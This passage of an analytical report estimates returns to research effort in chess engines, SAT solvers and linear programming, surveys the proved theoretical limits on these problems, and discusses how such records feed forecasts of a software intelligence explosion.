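4. Read the new median and interval for r from the weighted combinations.

The SAT case shows how a single observation can narrow such a wide range. The published figures imply that the number of SAT authors doubled about every 8.3 years. If r were 1, efficiency would typically also double every 8.3 years, for a gain of about 6-fold between 1997 and 2018. Erdil and colleagues assumed that efficiency doubled every two years, a gain of about 1,400-fold. Such a large gain is improbable if r is near 1, so values in that range lose most of their probability. Values near 4 fit well because, on that assumption, efficiency doubled about four times for each doubling of authors.

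Erdil and colleagues also applied the method to computer vision and to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The table adds the result of simply dividing the growth rates:

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | r from dividing growth rates | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
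| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |

Efficiency grew much faster in computer vision than in SAT, but the estimate of r is much lower for computer vision because its number of authors also grew very fast, doubling in a little over a year. The number of authors grew at similar rates in SAT and LP, doubling about every 8.3 and 9.5 years respectively, so almost all of the difference between their estimates of r (3.54 and 1.08) comes from the assumed rates of improvement.

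The LP interval is too wide to be of much use. At its lower end, doubling effort eventually adds 19% to efficiency, and at its upper end it multiplies efficiency by 8.5.

The medians also depend on the priors. Erdil and colleagues set the prior for how fast efficiency grows so that efficiency and effort would typically grow together at steady rates, and they acknowledge that this choice has a significant effect. When actual progress is much slower than this prior implies, the method tends to attribute the shortfall to diminishing returns and produce a lower estimate of r.

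One data point per field is too few to test whether the model fits. For this reason, Epoch AI, the research group that published the paper, gives more weight to Stockfish in its summary. It also says there that none of the four fields has an r significantly above 1. This conflicts with the paper's result for SAT, whose 90% interval starts at 1.28, though that result rests on the weakest figure of the four.

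### Where the SAT figure comes from

The two-year doubling in SAT efficiency is an inference by Erdil and colleagues, not a measurement. Fichte and colleagues had concluded that better algorithms mattered "at least as much" as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues used Moore's law, under which hardware efficiency doubles every two years, and assigned the same rate to algorithms.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) similarly concludes from the same experiment that algorithms had been "just as impactful" as hardware. This fairly summarizes how many formulas the solvers finished, but those counts don't give a rate of improvement, and "at least as much" sets only a lower limit.

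Moore's law also overestimates how much faster the newer computer ran a SAT solver. Doubling every two years would have made it about 1,000 times faster after 20 years, but its clock speed was only 6.4 times higher, and Koch and colleagues measured a speedup of about 20 between another pair of computers of roughly similar ages. The speedup was probably larger for Fichte and colleagues, whose old computer was slower, but still far below 1,000.

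If the newer computer was 40 times faster and algorithms contributed as much as hardware, algorithms also brought a 40-fold gain in 20 years. With the same growth in authors, dividing the growth rates then gives r = 2.2 instead of 4.2. A 20-fold gain gives r = 1.8. The true gain from algorithms may be larger than the gain from hardware, and r may be higher, because the wrong answers in the experiment favoured the old solvers. But the published median of 3.54 results from the assumed thousandfold speedup, and the interval around it doesn't include uncertainty about that assumption.

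### Linear programming's fast and slow periods

If the exponent is stable, estimates of r from different periods of the same field should be similar. LP allows a rough test, which is again this report's own calculation and not the paper's.

Bixby found a 3,300-fold speedup between 1988 and 2004, or 11.7 doublings in 16 years. For the later period, Koch and colleagues found a ninefold speedup, or 3.2 doublings, which Erdil and colleagues spread over the 20 years from 1998 to 2018. The earlier period had 4.6 times as many doublings per year.

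Erdil and colleagues' figures imply that the number of LP authors doubled every 9.5 years in the later period. They give no author counts for the years before 1998. If the number had grown at the same rate in the earlier period, the two values of r would be:

| Period | Doublings of efficiency per year | Doublings of authors per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2004 | 0.73 | 0.105 (assumed) | 7.0 |
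| 1998–2018 | 0.16 | 0.105 | 1.5 |

For r to be 1.5 in both periods, the number of authors would have had to double every two years between 1988 and 2004, about a 200-fold increase. Karmarkar's method brought new people into the field in the 1980s, but an increase of that size is hard to believe. Without the advantage of choosing among three methods, the first speedup is still at least 1,100-fold and its r is 6.0, so that advantage doesn't account for the difference between the periods. The periods also overlap by six years, but most of the early gains came before 1997, so removing the overlap would probably make the difference larger.

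This test divides growth rates, which was misleading for Stockfish. A field that starts far above its long-run pace can slow down sharply even if its exponents never change. A stable exponent could therefore explain the slowdown, but only if progress was very fast at the start. If λ is 1 and the number of authors grew steadily, the law of motion can match both the 3,300-fold gain and the later slow pace only if solvers became more than 50 times faster in the first year. Bixby's records don't show this. Some of the largest gains came years later, for example when dual simplex matured around 1994.

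A burst of progress fits the LP record better than a single value of r with the number of authors as the measure of effort. CPLEX's developers could draw on decades of unused ideas, such as the dual simplex method of 1954, and any count that starts in 1988 leaves out the people who developed those ideas. Effort on the solvers themselves may also have fallen after 2004 while the number of authors kept rising, since people who apply LP to new problems also publish papers about it. If so, the estimate of r for the later period would be too low.

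### Effort may follow progress

All these estimates assume that effort affects progress and not the reverse. But volunteers may lend more machines to Fishtest when Stockfish is improving quickly, and developers may submit more patches when a new method such as NNUE gives them more ideas to try. The number of tests and the pace of progress would then rise together even if extra tests achieved little, and the estimate of λ would be too high.

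The bias can also go the other way. If developers respond to a lack of progress by testing more, heavy testing will coincide with slow progress and the estimate of λ will be too low. Erdil and colleagues say they can't tell which effect is stronger.

Economists usually deal with this problem by finding something that changes effort for reasons unrelated to how promising the work is. For example, a company might lend Fishtest thousands of machines because its offices are closed for the holidays. If progress then sped up, extra testing would be the likely cause. Erdil and colleagues looked for something like this but found nothing with enough data. They think the problem could overturn their finding that effort matters for Stockfish.

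### Tests and authors are imperfect measures of effort

A Fishtest run counts as one test whether the patch changes a single number or introduces a new network. Weaker patches can also raise the number of tests, because Fishtest stops a test early when the patch is clearly bad, which lets the same machines finish more tests per day.

The number of tests may also have grown at a different rate from the work of the people who think of the patches. If the number of tests grew as the square of the number of developers, an r of 0.825 for tests would be 1.65 for developers. Both values would be correct, the first as a measure of returns to computing power for testing and the second as a measure of returns to people's work.

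One way to combine developer time and computing power is to weight each by its cost. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) does this for AI research, averaging the growth rates of the number of human researchers, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers, weighted by spending on each. Doing the same for Stockfish would require pricing unpaid developers' time and the use of volunteers' computers.

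Author counts have similar problems. The number of authors publishing SAT papers grew by about 8% a year, while entries in the SAT competition grew by about 4% a year between 2006 and 2025. When r is estimated by dividing growth rates, measuring effort by entries instead of authors raises the estimate from 4.2 to 8.7, though entries are also a crude measure.

Ideas such as NNUE also come from outside the group being counted. If this outside work grew faster than testing did, total effort rose by more than the test counts show and the estimate of r is too high; if it grew more slowly, the estimate is too low.

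Better computers may also help directly, by making slower methods practical. Chan and colleagues point out that estimates for AI come from years when computing power grew very quickly, so some of the gains attributed to research may have depended on that growth. The estimates of r would then be too high for a future in which research effort grows but computing power doesn't. The same argument applies to solvers, though their hardware improved more slowly.

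### Separating λ from β

When effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, very different pairs of exponents fit equally well. With the SAT figures, λ = 0.83 and β = 0.2 fit the observed growth rates as well as λ = 4.2 and β = 1. Both pairs have about the same ratio λ/β, so we can estimate r but not λ and β separately. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same point about AI research.

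For SAT, the 90% interval for λ runs from 0.39 to 11.3, not much narrower than the prior's 0.08 to 12.7. For LP, it runs from 0.22 to 5.8. The medians for λ and β are 2.1 and 0.65 in SAT, and 1.26 and 1.29 in LP. These medians mostly reflect the priors and shouldn't be used to predict how quickly either field would respond to a surge of effort.

Stockfish is different because its test counts fluctuated instead of growing in step with its efficiency, so Erdil and colleagues could estimate both exponents with fairly small standard errors. The rougher comparison of Stockfish's pace before and after Fishtest suggested a λ of about 0.2 instead of 0.39. Either value implies strongly diminishing returns to adding effort all at once.

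### Comparison with the US economy

Erdil and colleagues fitted almost the same model, but without the jumps, to American productivity from 1948 to 2014, using data from Bloom and colleagues. The best fit was λ = 1.33 and β = 5.42, which gives r = 0.245. Dividing productivity growth of 1.41% a year by research effort growth of 5.15% a year gives a similar r of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' method implies about 0.32.

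The standard error of r across 100 bootstrap fits was 17.4. It was this large because 6 of the fits had a negative λ, which would mean that more research slows progress, and because dividing one uncertain number by another can produce extreme values. Among the other 94 fits, the median r was 0.251 and the standard error was 0.056. The returns to research are therefore known fairly precisely if research does raise productivity, but the evidence that it does is weak (p = 0.13 for any effect).

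All the estimates for software are higher than this. Epoch AI takes the difference as a sign that returns to software research may be substantially higher than returns to research in general. But doubling productivity means the whole economy produces twice as much from the same labour and capital, while doubling a solver's efficiency means halving the computation for one task, so a higher r for Stockfish doesn't show that its developers were better at finding ideas or that their work was worth more. The comparison is more useful as a warning against assuming that r is the same for all kinds of research.

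### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has applied these methods to AI, and the estimates for chess, SAT and LP are largely unchanged since 2024. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the same Bayesian method for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring effort by published papers. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Only the interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, was entirely above 1.

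Ho and Whitfill also measured effort for language models by combining the growth of OpenAI's staff with the growth of its spending on computing power, giving spending two thirds of the weight. In logarithmic terms, staff grew by 0.85 a year, spending by 1.3 and efficiency by 1.1. Combined effort therefore grew by about 1.15 a year, and r is about 0.96. When they measured effort by papers instead, the estimate for the same field was about twice as high.

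Ho and Whitfill are also sceptical of the separate exponents. Some estimates of λ are above 1, which they call unrealistic and attribute to the lack of data. They still hope the overall ratio is reliable, but think that further statistical work on existing data would add little and that experiments would now be more informative.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* starts from similar evidence on AI and adjusts it for limits on computing power and for AI systems becoming more capable. Its range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The adjustments are judgments, so this estimate isn't fitted in the same sense as the others.

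*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might automate the economy, summarises the 2024 results as returns "on the order of 1.25" across several software fields, including chess. It sensibly allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in β. The 1.25 figure lies between the estimates for the individual fields and is not the estimate for any of them. The Stockfish value could be above or below 1, the SAT value depends on an assumed speedup, and the LP value differs several-fold between periods.

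## What theory says about the room left for improvement

Neither the timings nor the estimates of r show how much improvement is left, so the slowdown in linear programming (LP) may not mean that little remains. A mathematical proof can sometimes set a limit. If every possible program needs at least a million steps to solve a problem, and the best one today takes two million, efficiency can at most double. Mathematicians have proved few limits of this kind for chess, SAT or LP. Most of their proven limits apply only to one method, or describe how difficulty grows with problem size without giving the number of steps needed at any particular size.

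### A survey of 113 families of algorithms

Sherry and Thompson (2021) traced the history of 113 families of algorithms in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, the published version of their survey. A family consists of the exact algorithms for one problem, such as the 18 that sort a list by comparing its entries. To choose the families, they took 11 areas that many leading computer science departments teach and looked for a widely used textbook in each area for each decade since the 1960s. They included every family that at least one of the 57 textbooks they found treated as important.

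They rated each algorithm by how fast its number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n, in the worst case. If an algorithm takes about n² steps, a problem ten times larger takes 100 times as long. A new algorithm counted as an improvement only if it lowered this growth rate. The results depend heavily on problem size:

| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
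|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even for large problems. But 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because a new algorithm replaced exponential growth in the number of steps with polynomial growth, which is no faster than a fixed power of n.

Progress came in rare, large steps. The average algorithm family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. But this is partly a result of the measure, which counts only improvements in growth rate. It leaves out years of steady tuning, even if the program ends up running ten times faster.

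Improvements also became less common after the 1970s, when 34% of the known algorithm families improved. Sherry and Thompson could not tell whether this was because the remaining ideas were harder to find, researchers had turned to approximate methods, or some algorithms were already optimal.

### Why worst cases miss the gains in solvers

In Marques-Silva's timings, the move from DPLL to CDCL in SAT solving cut the time to solve one formula from more than 3,000 seconds to 0.01 seconds. This move counts as no progress by the survey's measure, because both methods can take exponentially many steps.

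Worst-case guarantees can rank methods in a different order from their speed on real problems. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed linear programs on which Dantzig's simplex method visits every corner, about 10^15 of them with 50 variables. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan gave the first proof that an LP method, the ellipsoid method, always finishes in a polynomial number of steps. It starts with an ellipsoid large enough to contain a solution and tests the centre. If the centre breaks a constraint, the method discards the half on the wrong side, encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid and repeats. But it is so slow on real problems that the leading solvers still use simplex and barrier methods.

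Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng later found a reason for the mismatch. They proved that, for one version of simplex, small random changes to the numbers in a problem make the expected number of steps polynomial. The bad cases exist, but a user is very unlikely to meet one by accident.

### The fall of the exponential time hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which became the standard conjecture about how hard SAT is. According to ETH, there is some constant c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT, where each clause has at most three literals (variables or their negations), needs at least about 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables. If c were 0.1, ten more variables would double the work, so a solver 1,000 times as efficient could handle only about 100 more variables in the worst case.

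ETH turned out to be false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an algorithm that OpenAI published in October 2026. Apart from a constant in the exponent, the algorithm takes about 2^(n · log log n / √log n) steps. The factor multiplying n shrinks towards zero as formulas grow, so it eventually falls below any fixed c. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports a similar algorithm, which an internal Claude model found on 16 October without human input.

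The factor shrinks extremely slowly. If we ignore the constant, it is still about 0.97 for a million variables, so the algorithm is hardly better than trying every combination. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm does try every combination for every formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) finds that algorithms of this type can't beat the best older ones below about 2^6,000 variables, which is far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

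Disproving the best-known conjectured limit on SAT therefore didn't make any practical solver faster. The limit hadn't constrained solvers in practice either, since competition winners often solve formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables by exploiting their structure.

An older and weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, has survived. Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990 that no algorithm solves every formula of length L in 2^(L^0.99) steps, or with any other fixed power below 1 in place of 0.99. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that the new algorithms are consistent with this hypothesis, and that many limits researchers had derived from ETH for other problems still follow from it, with slightly smaller exponents. But nobody has proved even the much weaker claim that SAT has no polynomial algorithm, which is the P ≠ NP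 conjecture.

### Pigeonhole formulas and the limits of CDCL

CDCL has a proved limit, which concerns resolution, a rule that combines two clauses into one. From "A or x" and "B or not x", resolution derives "A or B". A formula has no solution exactly when repeated use of this rule leads to an empty clause, which nothing can satisfy.

CDCL solvers learn their clauses by resolution. In the earlier example, the solver started from "not r or s", "not r or not t" and "not p or not s or t". Combining the first and third removes s and gives "not p or not r or t". Combining that with the second removes t and gives "not p or not r", the clause the solver learned. When a pure CDCL solver shows that a formula has no solution, its learned clauses form a resolution proof. The solver therefore needs at least as many steps as the shortest resolution proof, however well it guesses.

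In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution proofs can be extremely long. His example was the pigeonhole formula, which describes putting n + 1 pigeons into n holes with no two sharing a hole. For three pigeons and two holes, it has six variables, such as "pigeon 1 is in hole 2". Three clauses require each pigeon to be in some hole, and six more prevent any two pigeons from sharing one. The formula obviously has no solution, but Haken showed that the shortest resolution proof of this grows exponentially with n.

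Counting gives a much shorter proof. Write each variable as 1 for true and 0 for false:

1. For any hole, each pair of pigeons adds up to at most 1. Adding the three pairs and halving the result shows that the hole holds at most 1.5 pigeons.
2. The number of pigeons is whole, so the hole holds at most one, and two holes hold at most two.
3. Each pigeon is in at least one hole, so the holes hold at least three. This contradicts step 2.

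Halving and rounding down also produced a cutting plane in the workshop example. Proofs that use this step stay short as the number of pigeons grows. In 1976 Stephen Cook showed that resolution also has short proofs if new variables are allowed to stand for combinations of old ones.

Several recent solvers use methods that go beyond resolution, so Haken's theorem does not cover them. The 2023 competition winner adds new variables, though only of a simple kind. The 2026 winner looks for symmetries, which the pigeonhole problem has because the pigeons are interchangeable. The rook specialist that AI agents wrote proves its result by counting. Preprocessing gets around the theorem only if it also goes beyond resolution. SatELite removes variables by resolution, so the theorem still applies.

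Resolution also helps explain why CDCL was such an advance over DPLL. DPLL corresponds to a restricted form of resolution in which a proof must derive a clause again each time it uses that clause, which makes the shortest proof exponentially longer for some formulas. In 2011 Knot Pipatsrisawat and Adnan Darwiche showed that CDCL with restarts can match general resolution to within a polynomial factor, given the right guesses.

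Nobody knows how many of the unsolved competition formulas are out of reach for resolution, because short proofs may exist that solvers fail to find. Progress on formulas that have no solution has been slow since 2014, which could mean that CDCL is close to its limit or that solvers still guess badly. The limit does not apply to formulas that have a solution, since a lucky series of guesses can find one quickly. Much stronger proof systems, such as resolution that can introduce new variables, have no known limit of this kind, because nobody has found a formula that provably needs exponentially long proofs in them.

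### Linear programming in matrix multiplication time

Theorists have greatly improved LP's worst-case guarantee since the ellipsoid method. The table shows how the number of steps grows with problem size for dense problems (those where most entries in the constraint matrix are nonzero) with about as many constraints as variables. It omits a factor that depends on the required accuracy.

| Year | Algorithm | Growth in steps |
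|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Khachiyan's ellipsoid method | n^6 |
| 1984 | Karmarkar's interior-point method | n^3.5 |
| 1989 | Pravin Vaidya's interior-point method | n^2.5 |
| 2019 | Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song's method | about n^2.37 |

Improvements in the theoretical bound have had little to do with improvements in solvers. For these dense problems, the exponent in the bound did not change between 1989 and 2019. Yet CPLEX made most of its 3,300-fold gain in the first years of that period, and simplex had already begun to improve again before the bound did in 2019.

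Cohen, Lee and Song started from a barrier method, which takes about √n steps and solves a system of equations at each one. Most numbers in the system barely change from one step to the next, so their algorithm keeps the inverse of the old system and updates only the parts that have changed enough to matter. All the steps together take about as much computation as multiplying two n × n matrices once.

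Their bound is the sum of three terms:

n^ω + n^(2.5 − α/2) + n^(2 + 1/6)

Here ω (omega) is the exponent of matrix multiplication, so multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^ω steps. Alpha (α) is the largest number for which multiplying an n × n matrix by an n × n^α matrix takes about n² steps, hardly more than reading the n × n matrix. In 2019 the best known values were about 2.37 for ω and 0.31 for α, so the first term was the largest.

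### A plateau, a jump and a floor

The ordinary way of multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to 2.81, and by the late 1980s Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had reduced it to 2.376. Over the next 37 years the record fell by less than 0.005. François Le Gall called the gains since 1987 "small and … extremely difficult to obtain" in Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024). Alman and Li (2026) note that the only known lower limit was 2, since a program must at least read the matrices, and that people often conjectured that 2 was the best possible exponent.

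Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes what happened next. In late September 2026 OpenAI reported an exponent below 2.258, and on 2 October it reached 9/4, or 2.25. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, soon gave an explicit algorithm. On 24 November OpenAI proved that no algorithm can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4.

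The exponent neither stayed near 2.37, as someone extrapolating the plateau in early 2026 would have expected, nor turned out to be 2, as many specialists expected. There was already reason to doubt the extrapolation. Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and Le Gall proved in 2015 that broad versions of the leading approach could never get below about 2.31, but this limit applied only to that approach, and the new algorithm used a different one. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, then showed that the new approach could not get below 9/4. Whether 9/4 was another plateau remained unknown until the proof of 24 November settled the question.

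For LP, the first term of the 2019 bound falls to n^2.25. The second term depends on α, and *Rectangular matrix multiplication from polynomial products* (Uznański, 2026) shows that α is at least 1/2. With α = 1/2, the second term is also n^2.25, so the whole bound is about n^2.25. If constants stayed the same, this would cut the running time by a factor of about 5 for a problem with a million variables. *A Matrix Lee-Sidford Barrier and Faster Semidefinite Programming* (2026) already uses the new exponent for a generalisation of LP.

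The proved lower bound on matrix multiplication limits only those LP algorithms that multiply dense n × n matrices, which need at least n^2.25 steps. Another algorithm might avoid these multiplications. The only obvious lower bound for dense LP is the n² steps needed to read the problem.

Two other results of November 2026 show how much the choice of method can matter. A simplex solver moves along edges from corner to corner of the feasible region. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports that the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false, which means that on some problems even the shortest route between two corners takes more than polynomially many steps. No rule for choosing the next corner can therefore make simplex fast from every starting point.

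The other result concerns strongly polynomial algorithms, whose number of arithmetic steps depends on the number of variables and constraints but not on how large or precise the numbers are. According to *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026), earlier work had shown that the usual path-following barrier methods can't be strongly polynomial. But Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that OpenAI has found an LP algorithm that is.

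### Why practical LP solvers are little affected

Fast matrix multiplication has so far mattered little to the solvers people use. Coppersmith and Winograd's algorithm and its successors have such enormous constant factors that Sherry and Thompson could find no implementation of them. In the 65% of algorithm families for which they could count the steps of the first and last algorithms, however, lower growth rates did not generally come with larger constants.

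The constraint matrices of real linear programs are also mostly zeros. In Bixby's airline model, a first-order method can multiply the constraint matrix by a vector with about 90,000 multiplications, while a dense matrix with a row and a column for each constraint would have almost 20 million entries. Solvers gain more from preserving the zeros than from multiplying dense matrices quickly, and a lower exponent for dense matrix multiplication doesn't help preserve them.

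### Perfect play in chess

Chess is a finite game, so with perfect play every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. People have computed the result for all positions with up to seven pieces. Nobody has proved the result for the starting position, though most experts expect a draw.

Perfect play caps an engine's score. If the starting position is a draw, even a perfect engine can only draw against another engine that makes no losing mistake. Near this cap, most games are draws, so even large improvements barely change the score. An engine that goes from losing one game in 100 against a perfect player to losing one in 1,000, and draws the rest, gains only about 3 Elo points.

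The improvement that testers can measure with unbalanced openings is also capped. Each such opening is either a win or a draw with perfect play, so two perfect engines that each play both sides would always tie the pair of games. Testers can choose openings near the border between a win and a draw, where mistakes are most likely to change the result, but stronger engines will make fewer mistakes there too.

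Engines can keep getting more efficient after their ratings reach the maximum. Suppose one engine needs a day per move to play perfectly and a later one needs a second. With a day per move they have the same rating, but the later engine is 86,400 times as efficient. When ratings at the top are flat, matches that give the newer engine less time, like those between Stockfish 17 and 14, can show whether efficiency is still growing.

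No one has proved a useful lower bound on the computation that perfect chess requires. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play in a version of chess on boards of any size takes exponential time as the board grows. Unlike ETH, this is a theorem, but it doesn't apply to the ordinary board, whose size is fixed. In principle, a program could look up each move in a table of the roughly 5 × 10^44 legal positions. Nobody could build the table, but because it could exist in principle, the theorem can't rule out a very fast perfect engine.

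### Which limits are proved

Proofs that cover every possible algorithm are rare and weak. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, the matrix multiplication paper contains the first proof that checking a list for duplicates takes more than a constant number of logical operations per entry. Limits for problems of this kind had never gone beyond a constant multiple of the list's length. The limits relevant to solvers and engines are:

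| Limit | Status | Distance from present programs |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying dense matrices takes about n^2.25 steps | Proved in 2026 | For n = 1,000, the ordinary method uses about 350 times the proved minimum number of multiplications |
| Dense LP takes at least n² steps | Proved, since a program must read the input | The best guarantee is about n^2.25, but practical solvers use other methods |
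| Pure CDCL takes exponential time on pigeonhole formulas | Proved in 1985 | Solvers reach this limit today unless they add other techniques |
| SAT has no algorithm much faster than exponential | Conjectured in 1990 | Unknown for real formulas, and no bar to solving many large ones |
| No chess engine can score better than perfect play | Proved | Unknown, but frequent draws suggest that top engines are close in long games from balanced positions |

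Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices provably takes at least about 2.8 million multiplications, and the ordinary method uses a billion. A better algorithm could therefore cut that number by a factor of at most about 350, but no known algorithm comes close to the lower bound at this size.

None of these limits explains the slow years in LP after 2004. The only proved lower bound for dense LP is still below the best guaranteed running time, and practical solvers have become faster since then. A proved limit applies to the core method of SAT solvers, but developers can add techniques that it doesn't cover. Either field could still run out of improvements, but no one can predict when from current mathematics.

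## Use of these records in forecasts of AI research

Forecasters of AI research work mostly from past records because mathematics doesn't show how far a solver can still improve, let alone an AI system. They want to know what will happen if AI systems take over improving AI. If progress then keeps speeding up on a fixed stock of computers, they call it a software intelligence explosion. Both sides of the debate about such an explosion have cited chess.

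### Why forecasters look at solvers

Solver research resembles AI research in that its product is code, so an improvement needs no new factory or clinical trial. Improvements are also easy to measure, and the records cover decades of both slow and fast progress.

AI's own records are poorer than those of these three fields. A 2026 post in Epoch AI's newsletter, which publishes its writers' personal views, collects estimates of the yearly fall in the computation needed to train a language model to a given level. Their margins of error span factors of 1.1 to 300 a year. Developers often keep the amount of computation secret, and models master the standard tests too quickly for researchers to track progress on any one test for long.

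Some advances in AI are also hard to measure. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by training an existing model to hold useful conversations and adding a simple interface. In contrast, a solver's improvement can be measured by how much faster it finishes the same problem.

### Opposite readings of chess

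Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, listed the improvement of chess programs among the evidence people use on this question, along with human evolution and Moore's law. He used chess partly to show how much room there is above human performance. Deep Rybka 3, running on a computer that performed 2.8 billion operations a second, was far stronger than Kasparov, even though Kasparov's brain had about 10^14 connections between neurons. Yudkowsky inferred that a brain uses only part of its computing power in chess, and he suspected the same of science.

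This bears on how far software might improve, but not on how much effort each step takes. To estimate that effort, Yudkowsky wanted each side to write down curves relating investment to improvement, and then discard those that don't fit the historical record. He distrusted forecasts based on a single past trend, because people pick different trends and each finds their own choice obvious.

In a 2018 blog post, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy used chess to argue against an intelligence explosion. Chess engines' Elo ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the performance of algorithms grew exponentially. If designing better AI follows the same pattern, each doubling of a machine's intelligence adds only a fixed amount to its skill as a designer. By the post's calculation, intelligence would then grow as T log T, where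 T is time, which is barely faster than linear growth.

That argument depends on the choice of scale. A straight line in Elo corresponds to roughly exponential growth in efficiency. If better software mainly means more copies of an AI researcher on the same computers, efficiency is the right measure, and a steady rise in Elo is not evidence against an explosion. If research needs ideas that no number of weaker researchers would have, a scale of ability may be more relevant. Ho and Whitfill think this could change the forecast in either direction. A small rise in ability might help as much as adding a great many researchers, but ability has probably grown more slowly than efficiency.

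### The weight each field receives

In 2024, Erdil and colleagues fitted the law of motion to Stockfish, which was part of what Yudkowsky had asked for. Epoch AI relies most on the resulting estimate, which is based on the best data. Forethought gives most weight to computer vision, with an r of 1.4, because that field is closer to modern AI. It also lists Epoch AI's central estimates for chess (0.8), LP (1.1) and SAT (3.5), but considers all three less relevant.

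Chess has the best data of these fields and is the only one with a central estimate below 1, the threshold for an explosion. A forecaster who relies on chess therefore starts just below the threshold, while one who relies on the field most similar to AI research starts above it.

Efficiency can rise a lot in the short run even if each doubling takes longer than the last. Forethought works through a case where r is 0.7 and AI systems double their efficiency in the first month. Each further doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, and efficiency rises about thirtyfold within a year.

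Forethought also tried to estimate r for algorithms in general. The median improvement in Sherry and Thompson's survey was 28% a year for very large problems, and the number of American programmers and computer science graduates had grown by about 7% a year since 1970. Dividing the two gives an r of about 4, which Forethought says to take "with an especially large grain of salt". The caution is warranted, because most programmers don't work on new algorithms and the result depends on problem size. The survey's median was 15% for problems of size one million, which would make r about 2, and 6% for problems of size one thousand, which would make it just under 1.

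In August 2025 Forethought published a more detailed forecast. Its calculation of r starts from computer vision and doesn't use the solver estimates:

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Computer vision, efficiency of training | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable systems | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
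| Researchers no longer get larger machines to design for | 1.7 |
| Researchers use up easier improvements before AI takes over | 1.2 |

The adjustments to r are much larger than the difference between its final value and 1. Forethought's first adjustment doubles r, based on small machine-learning experiments that suggested a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggested 2.5. Using 1.7 instead, with the other adjustments unchanged, gives a final r of about 1.0.

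### Fixed problems and new ones

Solver developers work on the same problem for years, while AI researchers keep adding tasks that earlier systems couldn't do. The solver records may therefore describe a late stage of research, in which specialists compete for small gains, while a younger field such as AI may still have large, simple ideas to find.

Chess engines, SAT solvers and linear programming (LP) have each had major new methods (NNUE, conflict-driven clause learning and dual simplex, respectively) followed by years of refinement. Much of the work at AI companies is also refinement, such as adjusting training settings and filtering data. Returns to research effort can differ greatly between the two stages. For LP, dividing growth rates gave an r several times higher for 1988–2004 than for the following period. A forecaster would therefore need to know which stage AI research will have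 reached when AI systems take it over, and this can't be learned from the records of other fields.

A narrow task can also make progress look faster than it is, because some methods exploit features specific to that task. The specialized SAT solvers written by AI agents are an extreme case. AI research needs methods that work across many tasks, so its returns may be lower than those measured on a single benchmark.

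### Progress that depended on growing hardware

The estimates of r may be too high for a future with fixed hardware, as Chan and colleagues warned. Forethought gives two reasons. Larger computers let researchers run more experiments. They also make new kinds of algorithm worth inventing, so each increase in hardware may have made new easy improvements possible.

Forethought estimated the second effect from image recognition. OpenAI found that the computation needed to reach one fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. Epoch AI's estimate, which also counts progress at larger scales, was a halving every 9 months. Forethought therefore multiplied r by 9/16. OpenAI's measurement resembles Christiano's proposal to test a new chess engine on an old engine's computer, since both leave out gains that appear only on larger machines.

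The 2026 Epoch AI post describes stronger evidence from language models. Researchers compared the transformer, the design behind current models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10^15 training operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. Stockfish 17's advantage over Stockfish 14 also grew in longer games.

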